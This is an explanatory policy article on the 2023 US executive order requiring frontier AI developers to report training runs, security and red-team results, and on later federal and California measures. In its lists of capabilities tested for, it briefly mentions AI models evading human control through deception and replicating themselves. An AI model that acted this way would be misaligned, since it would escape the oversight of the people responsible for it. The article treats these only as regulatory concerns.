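# What became of the 2023 US reporting rules for frontier AI developers: Executive Order 14110 and the state and federal measures that followed

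## What Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. Most of it assigned tasks to federal departments, on subjects including hiring discrimination and the labeling of AI-made images, but Section 4.2 required companies building the most powerful AI models to report to the US Department of Commerce. They had to say what they were training or planned to train, how they protected it, and what their safety tests had found. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished a permanent reporting rule. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for developers of the largest models, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would again require reports to the federal government.

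### Foundation models, compute, weights and red teams

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very large and varied data (text, computer code, images) and can be used for many different tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. During training, computers run the data through the model and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, also called parameters. They matter for security because anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control.

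Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train a model. Section 4.2 uses both this total and the speed of the machines, measured in operations per second. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate it in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. It is a rough proxy, since two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in ability.

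Red-team testing takes its name from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The Biden administration defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, most often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's methods. A red team might spend weeks trying to get a model to give usable instructions for making a pathogen, then write up the results.

### Why the order leaned on a law from 1950

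A statute is a law that Congress passes, and it stands until Congress changes it. Statutes often let a department issue rules, which also bind companies. The department usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments before a rule becomes final, and withdrawing a final rule takes much the same steps. An executive order directs the executive branch. It is quicker to make and easier to undo, because the president issues it by signing it and the next president can cancel it the same way.

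An executive order has the force of law only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power in question, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The note singled out section 4.2 for placing obligations directly on private companies. Biden cited the Defense Production Act as his authority for requiring the reports on models and computing clusters.

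Congress passed that Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the Truman administration could steer industry toward defense production. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, traces it to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Three of its original seven parts, or titles, are still in force. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and other financial support to expand production. Title VII contains various other provisions, including a power to collect information from businesses.

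Section 4.2 cites the Defense Production Act without specifying a title, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identified Title VII's information-gathering power as the one Biden used. Section 705 of the Act lets the president require reports from any person when he considers them necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Neenan and Nicastro explain that the power had already been delegated to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department mostly used it to survey how well American industry could supply the country's defense. The department had not used it before to ask AI companies about their training runs.

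Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster treated the question as open. The president may use the Act only for "national defense," but Congress has widened that term to include protecting critical infrastructure, which is presumably why section 4.2 mentions both. The National Taxpayers Union objected more strongly in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, arguing that Congress in the 1950s almost certainly did not mean to give the president control or licensing power over technologies such as AI. That may well be right about Congress's intent, but section 4.2 required developers to report information, not to obtain licenses.

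Section 705 itself poses a harder problem. It lets the president demand what he needs to administer the Act, so Commerce would have had to connect a chatbot's red-team results to some purpose of the Act. Commerce had a respectable argument, because a 2003 amendment expressly allows studies of how far the industrial base can support national defense. The Washington Times (2024) reported that members of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability were still divided in March 2024 over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

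The Act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. Under the wording of Section 705, however, the power to demand information continues for two years after the Act expires.

### Which companies had to report, and on what

The order required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models." The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. When the order came out, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report on their future large models.

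Section 3(k) of the order defined the term. A dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting missing pieces of the data and needs no human to label the examples. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Biden administration gave examples of such tasks:

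- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model with the dangerous ability met the definition even if the version customers received had safeguards to prevent its use. This is sensible, because safeguards can fail and someone who steals the weights may be able to remove them.

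Section 3(k) was hard to use as a test of who had to report, though, because a company planning a model cannot know for certain what the model will be good at. The numerical thresholds in section 4.2 were meant to settle who had to report, but they didn't fully match the definition. They applied to "any model" trained with more than a certain amount of compute, while the required information concerned only dual-use foundation models. Morrison Foerster suggested that the drafters assumed any model above the threshold would meet the definition. That was a fair assumption for large general-purpose models, but less so for a specialized biology model, which might have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and be trained on narrow data.

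A company subject to the requirement had to report, on an ongoing basis, any current or planned work to train, develop or produce such a model, and to describe the physical and computer security around the training. The order was concerned with the integrity of training, and therefore with sabotage as well as theft. An intruder who tampers with training data can plant a flaw that the developer never notices.

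The company also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different, for instance when a developer stores its weights on another firm's servers.

Red-team results made up the rest, and here the Biden administration had a problem of timing. Commerce had 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body inside Commerce, had 270 days, until late July, to write guidance on how to run the tests. For the months in between, the order listed the subjects on which companies had to hand over any test results they had:

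- whether the model lowered the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or propagate itself.

Companies also had to describe what they had done to meet "safety objectives," such as changes that improved a model's performance on the tests. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the order did not specify those objectives.

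Until NIST finished its guidance, a company had to disclose the tests it had run, so one that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. After that, the reports were to cover performance in testing "based on" NIST's guidance. That phrase suggests that companies had to test, but it does not clearly require it.

### Computing clusters and foreign cloud customers

The order also required companies, individuals and other organizations to report any potential large-scale computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. A cluster is a group of machines connected so that they can work on one job. The report had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had. This duty applied whether or not the owner trained any models, so it also covered those who only rented out computing power.

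The order does not explain why Commerce needed both sets of reports, but a list of the country's largest clusters would have given officials some way to notice a large training run that no developer had reported.

Another provision applied to cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet and which the order calls providers of "Infrastructure as a Service". It rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The provision relied on an emergency declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

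The Biden administration told the Commerce Department to propose, within 90 days, regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model with potential for use in malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Because customers could avoid these reports by renting through foreign resellers, US providers would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not pass on the same information about its own customers.

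Commerce also had to propose rules within 180 days requiring foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Resellers would have to keep records of customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details, and the IP addresses they logged in from. Mondaq (2023), a legal commentary site, described this as one step beyond Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which covered foreign use of American cloud services. Commerce could exempt particular resellers or types of account.

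The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on models and clusters. For reports on cloud customers, it told Commerce only to propose regulations, so cloud providers would have no new obligations until Commerce issued a final rule.

### The interim thresholds

The order gave Commerce the job of defining which models and clusters were large enough to report, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and of updating the definitions regularly. Until Commerce did so, these figures applied:

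| Who reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Developers of models | More than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| Owners of computing clusters | Machines in a single data center, joined by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training |
| Cloud providers with foreign customers | A model that needs more than 10^26 operations and trains on a cluster of the kind in the row above |

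The order offers no reasons for any of the numbers, but it is possible to see what they did.

Morrison Foerster compared the threshold of 10^26 operations with the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, some 318 times fewer. The firm also cited a report in *Time* that an administration official had said at a briefing that the aim was to set the threshold above existing models, and that the next generation of leading models would probably cross it. The threshold may therefore have covered no models on the day the order was signed. A White House spokesperson had told *MIT Technology Review* that the mandate would apply to all future commercial AI models in the US, but the order's text is much narrower. Several later laws have kept the 10^26 figure.

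The threshold covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the reporting duty also covers models a company only plans to train. These provisions are consistent only if the threshold also counts the compute a company expects to use.

The reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower. Such data consists of strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins, and a model trained on it can predict or design new sequences much as a language model writes sentences. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a biology model trained with less compute than that could have been reportable. The threshold was probably lower because these models are specialized and need far less compute to become useful, including to someone with bad intentions. In the same order, the Biden administration commissioned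 a study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks and explicitly mentioned generative models trained on biological data.

The networking speed criterion distinguishes clusters suited to training from groups of unrelated servers. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and slow connections would leave them idle. Under the order, the machines in a cluster are "transitively connected," which means that if A links to B and B links to C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and C are not directly linked.

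At the cluster threshold's theoretical peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their peak; at a third of it, the same run would take about five weeks. The threshold therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in weeks. A cluster a tenth of the size could train the same model in roughly a year, but it would have fallen below the threshold, so the government would have learned of the model only from the developer's own report.

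Morrison Foerster put the cluster threshold at around 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a standard chip for AI training. The estimate assumes that each chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. A chip's peak speed depends on how operations are counted, and at half that speed, reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 chips.

The firm expected some companies, particularly those reluctant to share sensitive information with the government, to build models and clusters slightly below the thresholds. It recalled that Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under an earlier export limit. Because the cluster definition covered only machines in a single data center, an owner could also avoid reporting by spreading them over several sites. The order gave Commerce the power to revise the definitions, which could address both problems if Commerce used it.

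### Early reports, kept private, with no duty to fix anything

The model-reporting duty applied as soon as a company showed an intent to develop a covered model. Reports had to include planned activities, so officials could learn of a model before training began. The duty also applied to unreleased models, including those a company kept for its own staff. Both features matter for any comparison with later laws.

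The reports went to the federal government, and Section 4.2 made no provision for publishing them. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as codified, a company may request confidential treatment. Officials may then disclose the information only if the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. A willful leak carries the same maximum fine and prison term as a willful refusal to report. Outside researchers would have had no way to check what a company had told Commerce, or whether it had reported at all.

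The order set no revenue threshold for reporting. A start-up with no customers had to file the same reports as Google if it planned a large enough training run, although the cost of 10^26 operations would have kept most small firms from training at that scale in practice. The order imposed the duty to report models on "companies," so a university training a model of that size was arguably exempt, though it would have had to report its computing cluster.

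Section 4.2 also set no safety standard. It did not define a passing result for the tests or give Commerce the power to delay a training run or block a release. Companies had to describe the precautions they had taken, but the section set no minimum for them. A developer could have found that its model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, reported the finding to Commerce, and released the model the next day while complying fully with section 4.2.

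## From temporary surveys to a draft rule to revocation, 2024 to January 2025

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department until January 28, 2024 to start requiring reports. On January 26, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. BIS gave that date in its draft of the permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which it published in the Federal Register eight months later.

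### The survey of January 2024

BIS already ran surveys of this kind under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. It typically asks the companies in an industry about employment, supply chains, finances and research, often at the request of the military or NASA. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a control number from the White House budget office. That office had already approved the general form of BIS's surveys, so BIS could put its AI questions under the existing approval.

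Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described the survey the same day at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reported, but she did not explain what the government might do with the answers. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) described the administration as still preparing to use the Act. On January 29 the White House confirmed that agencies had used it to compel reports of "vital information, especially AI safety test results." Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, explained that officials wanted to know that AI systems were safe before the public got them, according to the law firm Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones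 (AI EO January Update)* (2024).

One survey could not provide everything Raimondo described. The order called for information on an ongoing basis, but a survey captures only what a company is doing and planning on the day it answers, and BIS mentioned only one in its notice. The survey also reached only companies that BIS already knew about. Commerce did compel reports in early 2024, but what it learned from them is not public. Although BIS wrote that it had collected information responsive to section 4.2, the notice does not list the recipients or give any findings. Section 705's confidentiality clause would have kept individual answers secret in any case.

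### Quarterly notices under the draft rule

BIS published the draft on September 11, 2024 and took comments for 30 days. The rule would have made anyone who crossed a threshold responsible for notifying BIS, even if BIS did not already know of them. Companies that had completed the survey would have reported only changes since then.

The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (with their foreign branches), and any individual located in the country. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centers, which the order had arguably left out. The schedule was as follows:

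| What the company would file | When |
|---|---|
| An email notice of any covered training run or cluster, current or planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers to BIS's follow-up questions | Within 30 days of receiving them |
| A corrected version of an incomplete filing | Within 14 days of hearing from BIS |
| Answers to requests for clarification | Within 7 days, unless BIS granted more time |
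| A statement that it had nothing to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after a quarter with covered activity |

A notice due on April 15 would list everything planned up to October 15. Since notices came every three months and looked six months ahead, BIS would normally have heard of a long-planned training run twice before it began. A run planned quickly could go unreported at first. If a developer decided in late April to start training in May, its first notice of the run would be due on July 15, when training might already be over.

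The emails would serve only as alerts, and companies would give the details when they answered BIS's questions. Those questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2. BIS also reserved the right to ask for "other information" on safety, reliability or national security risks.

The draft rule was looser than the order on red-team testing. The order had tied later reports to NIST's testing guidance, whereas BIS asked for results of "relevant" testing and left NIST out. A company that had done little testing would have had little to report, although BIS could have asked it why.

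### A different cluster test, and at most 15 companies

The threshold for models stayed at 10^26 operations, but BIS applied it to a "training run." It defined training to include fine-tuning, the later stages in which developers adjust a model that has already learned from most of its data. It did not say whether developers should add the operations from each stage together. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 4 × 10^25 in the second would cross the threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. BIS planned to cover models trained on biological data, which had a lower threshold of 10^23, in a separate survey.

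For clusters, BIS raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so owners of large clusters with slower connections would no longer have had to report them. It also dropped the order's condition that the machines sit in a single data center, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighboring sites. But BIS still required "data center networking" between the machines, and it is debatable whether a cable between two campuses qualifies.

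The threshold for peak speed stayed at 10^20 operations per second, but BIS added the words "without sparsity." Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often quote the higher speed this allows, which BIS's wording excludes. If Morrison Foerster used such a speed to estimate the number of chips, the new wording would have doubled its estimate.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies." That range is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed the likely candidates eight months earlier. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or nearly everything in use may still have been below the thresholds. BIS believed this was true of the threshold for models.

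The draft rule estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The estimate looks low for a company describing its security and test results every quarter, but even ten times as many hours would cost little compared with a training run this large.

BIS particularly wanted comments on how often companies should report, how it should store data that it called "extremely sensitive," and where to set the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted a stronger rule. Its submission, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), recommended broader quarterly reports that would give a truer picture of red-team results and safety practices. It also proposed a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware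 and a confidential channel for employees of the reporting companies. The channel addressed a weakness in the draft, which left BIS almost entirely dependent on what companies chose to tell it about themselves.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

BIS explained in the Federal Register notice how these reports would serve the national defense. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models in their products, BIS argued, and more capable models could improve those products further. The government therefore needed to know who could build such models and whether it should encourage more of them. The armed forces cannot rely on a model that fails unpredictably or that an enemy can disable, so the government also needed test results and security details. It wanted the red-team results on dangerous capabilities because it had to prepare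 the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority. Mehra conceded that section 705 is broadly worded but said the power serves only to administer the Act, which is meant to ensure that critical goods and services are available for defense. Earlier presidents had used it for minerals, the Trans-Alaska pipeline, synthetic fuels and, during the pandemic, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply. She argued that section 4.2 served mainly to inform future regulation and rested on vague worries about ethics, transparency and bias.

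Parts of this do not match the texts. The language Mehra quoted about ethical development, labeling and harm to workers comes from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023, in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents). Those sections introduce the whole order, which also dealt with jobs, privacy and civil rights. Section 4.2 itself asked about specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

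The argument from supply has a similar problem, because Section 705, which covers industry studies, does not require scarcity. That condition applies to Title I of the Act, which lets the government put its orders first. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" before using that power. If the government could study an industry only after a shortage began, the study would usually come too late.

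Mehra also raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant them. The Supreme Court applied it to an agency's powers in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Mehra argued, without cost figures, that compliance might be expensive. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours makes economic significance hard to show, even if the true figure was several times higher. Her argument on political significance was stronger. State legislators had introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, which suggests that lawmakers were actively considering how to regulate AI.

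Her strongest argument drew on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear connection between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The administration's own statements weakened its case for such a connection. Buchanan had talked about making sure products were safe before release. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the draft, it said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability." A judge who read those statements could reasonably suspect that Commerce wanted to oversee a civilian product and had added the defense rationale afterward.

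Some of the duties fit that rationale much better than others. Industrial surveys ordinarily cover subjects like how many companies can train a large model, where the big clusters are, and how well their owners protect them. Testing whether a chatbot can copy itself to another computer is harder to justify as part of such a survey. BIS said the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger, which is possible but sounds strained.

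Section 705 also contains a limit that got little attention in this dispute. The president must issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a competent authority has defined the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry, and only where no responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS could probably have shown that no agency had adequate data, but its open-ended category of "other information" is harder to reconcile with a defined scope and purpose. A quarterly filing with no end date also doesn't look much like a study, though the section does allow the president to require reports and record-keeping.

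On balance, Commerce had a stronger argument for the 2024 survey and cluster reports than for collecting every red-team result indefinitely. No court ruled on the dispute before the order was revoked. The two sides also disagreed less than the rhetoric suggests. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. She wanted a concrete link to defense needs and a specific threat, and a narrower version of section 4.2 might have provided both.

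Broader criticism of the Act has continued since the order was revoked. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes it as a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention, which administrations of both parties have used under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. That is a reason for Congress to narrow the Act, but a weaker argument that section 705, as it stands, excludes AI companies.

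### What Trump revoked, and what survived

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

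The instruction to Commerce to require reports lapsed immediately. The companies had little reporting to stop, because they had received the survey a year earlier and the quarterly filings existed only in a draft rule that was not binding.

BIS had not finalized that draft rule when Trump took office. It could not have issued the text unchanged afterward because the draft cited both Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act as its authority. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalized, though the entry is based on a November 2024 copy.

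The rule on foreign cloud customers was also still a draft, so cloud providers were not filing reports under it either. Commerce had proposed it in January 2024, as Mobile World Live reported.

The cloud proposal, however, did not depend on the Defense Production Act, and part of its legal basis survived. In the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023), a letter to Congress, Biden reported that he was building on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. Trump did not revoke that earlier order in 2025, so Commerce can still use it to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. When he revoked Biden's order, he ended the specific instruction to collect reports on those customers' AI training runs.

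NIST's guidance survived the revocation because it had never been binding. Biden had told NIST to write a supplement on generative AI for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. He had also told it to write one for its guide to secure software development. NIST published both supplements in July 2024, and companies can still use them without the order. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up inside NIST soon after Biden signed the order, also survived. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

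### The survey power since 2025

Trump left intact the Defense Production Act's survey power and Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that delegates it to Commerce. Congress has renewed the Act through a series of short extensions. After the Act lapsed in the fall of 2025, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026 and then to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service.

On September 2, 2026, Trump signed a temporary funding law that runs until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the law's extensions, moves the Act's expiry to the same day. In late October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still gave December 11 as the date when government funding and several major authorizations would run out.

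A longer renewal is pending. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill had no Senate companion by mid-August. The bill would expand the information the government collects internally about how agencies plan to use the Act, which is separate from reports by AI companies.

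It is uncertain whether the survey power would survive if Congress let the Act lapse again. Section 705 says the power continues for two years after the Act lapses. That is hard to reconcile with a note in the U.S. Code, which cites the Act's general expiry clause for the section's termination. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that are exempt from expiry, and section 705 is not one of them. A company that did not want to answer a survey after a lapse could argue that the power had expired.

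BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. As long as the Act remains in force, a president could direct BIS to send AI developers another questionnaire without new action by Congress. Trump has instead relied largely on voluntary arrangements with the companies, and the quarterly reporting requirement that BIS drafted in 2024 has never taken effect.

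## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports

While the Commerce Department was drafting its reporting rule in 2024, California legislators passed a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required AI developers to take precautions as well as describe them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and has been in force since January 1, 2026.

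### SB 1047: shutdowns, audits and a ban on unsafe releases

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The law firm Foley noted that the operations threshold matched the one in Biden's order. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

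Under the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to secure a model against theft and misuse before training it, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use, a restriction that Biden's order did not include.

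From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, including the theft of model weights, to the state attorney general. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Biden had wanted cloud providers to do for foreign customers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

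Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The lobbying was intense because, without a federal law, a California law would have become the de facto national standard (Brice, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024).

Some of the fiercest objections concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Critics feared that the shutdown requirement would make such releases impossible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The campaign for the bill added, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could still publish a model's weights after testing it and reaching a reasonable conclusion about the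 risks. These answers addressed the shutdown requirement but not the developer's duty to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model would not cause critical harm. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot stop other people from removing the safeguards.

The campaign also argued that leading developers were already doing similar testing and disclosure, and that Biden's order called for it too. The comparison was fair for testing and disclosure, but the ban on unsafe releases and the annual audits were new.

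### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on August 28, 2024. A month later, in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted any solution to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

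Senator Wiener replied in a press release that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He had a point, though someone who thinks size is the wrong thing to measure could consistently make both complaints. The objection about high-risk settings is weaker. It makes sense for AI systems that screen job applicants or read medical scans, where the setting creates the danger, but someone seeking help with a pathogen could get it from an ordinary chatbot at home.

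Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that the state had no role in addressing national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He also pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then developing guidance on national security risks. Trump revoked Biden's order less than four months later.

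### The working group and the turn to transparency

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, head of Berkeley's computing college. The group published its final report in June 2025. Wiener built SB 53 around the report, though it endorsed no particular bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, matches the group's recommendations to the bill's clauses one by one.

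The working group argued mainly that developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they might go wrong. It compared them to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. It concluded that policymakers should require developers to disclose the risks they find and what they do about them. The group also recommended protections for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and an incident reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for the public.

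Some evidence for urgency came from the companies' own documents. Google had written that a revision of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in the next few months might significantly help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. These were the developers' forecasts, not independent measurements, but they provided part of the analysis Newsom had demanded of where capabilities were heading.

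The group gave thresholds only limited support. It thought training compute might work best as an easy first filter to identify companies that deserved a closer look, and it wanted the state to be able to change both the threshold and the metric it used.

The working group thought disclosure was not enough. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers do not fully understand their own technology and outsiders have less commercial interest in the outcome. Commenters on its draft had warned that AI auditing was still an immature field with few agreed standards. In July, the Assembly committee compromised on annual audits of companies' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the legislature removed the audits before the final vote. California returned to the subject of auditors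 in 2026.

The bill changed in other ways between July and September:

| | Version agreed in committee, July 2025 | Law as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | Over $100 million a year | Over $500 million a year, including affiliates |
| Outside audits | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the company's website | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
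| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A model reaching one of the company's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable in itself |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a serious danger | $1 million |
| Who can change the definitions | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

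Nearly all of these changes made the law less demanding for companies. The changes to incident reporting matter most when comparing the law with the federal reports, because they removed two kinds of early warning.

The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. That vote is little evidence of support for the reporting duties, because later amendments in the Assembly added them, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 votes to 7 on September 12, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

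### Which companies the law covers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, keeping the threshold that Newsom had criticized a year earlier. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and left them to future legislation. The bill omits the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but most such models would fall outside SB 53 anyway, because a foundation model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use.

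Developers must add the operations used in the original training run to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) or other material modification. The Bureau of Industry and Security had left open in its draft rule whether to combine these stages.

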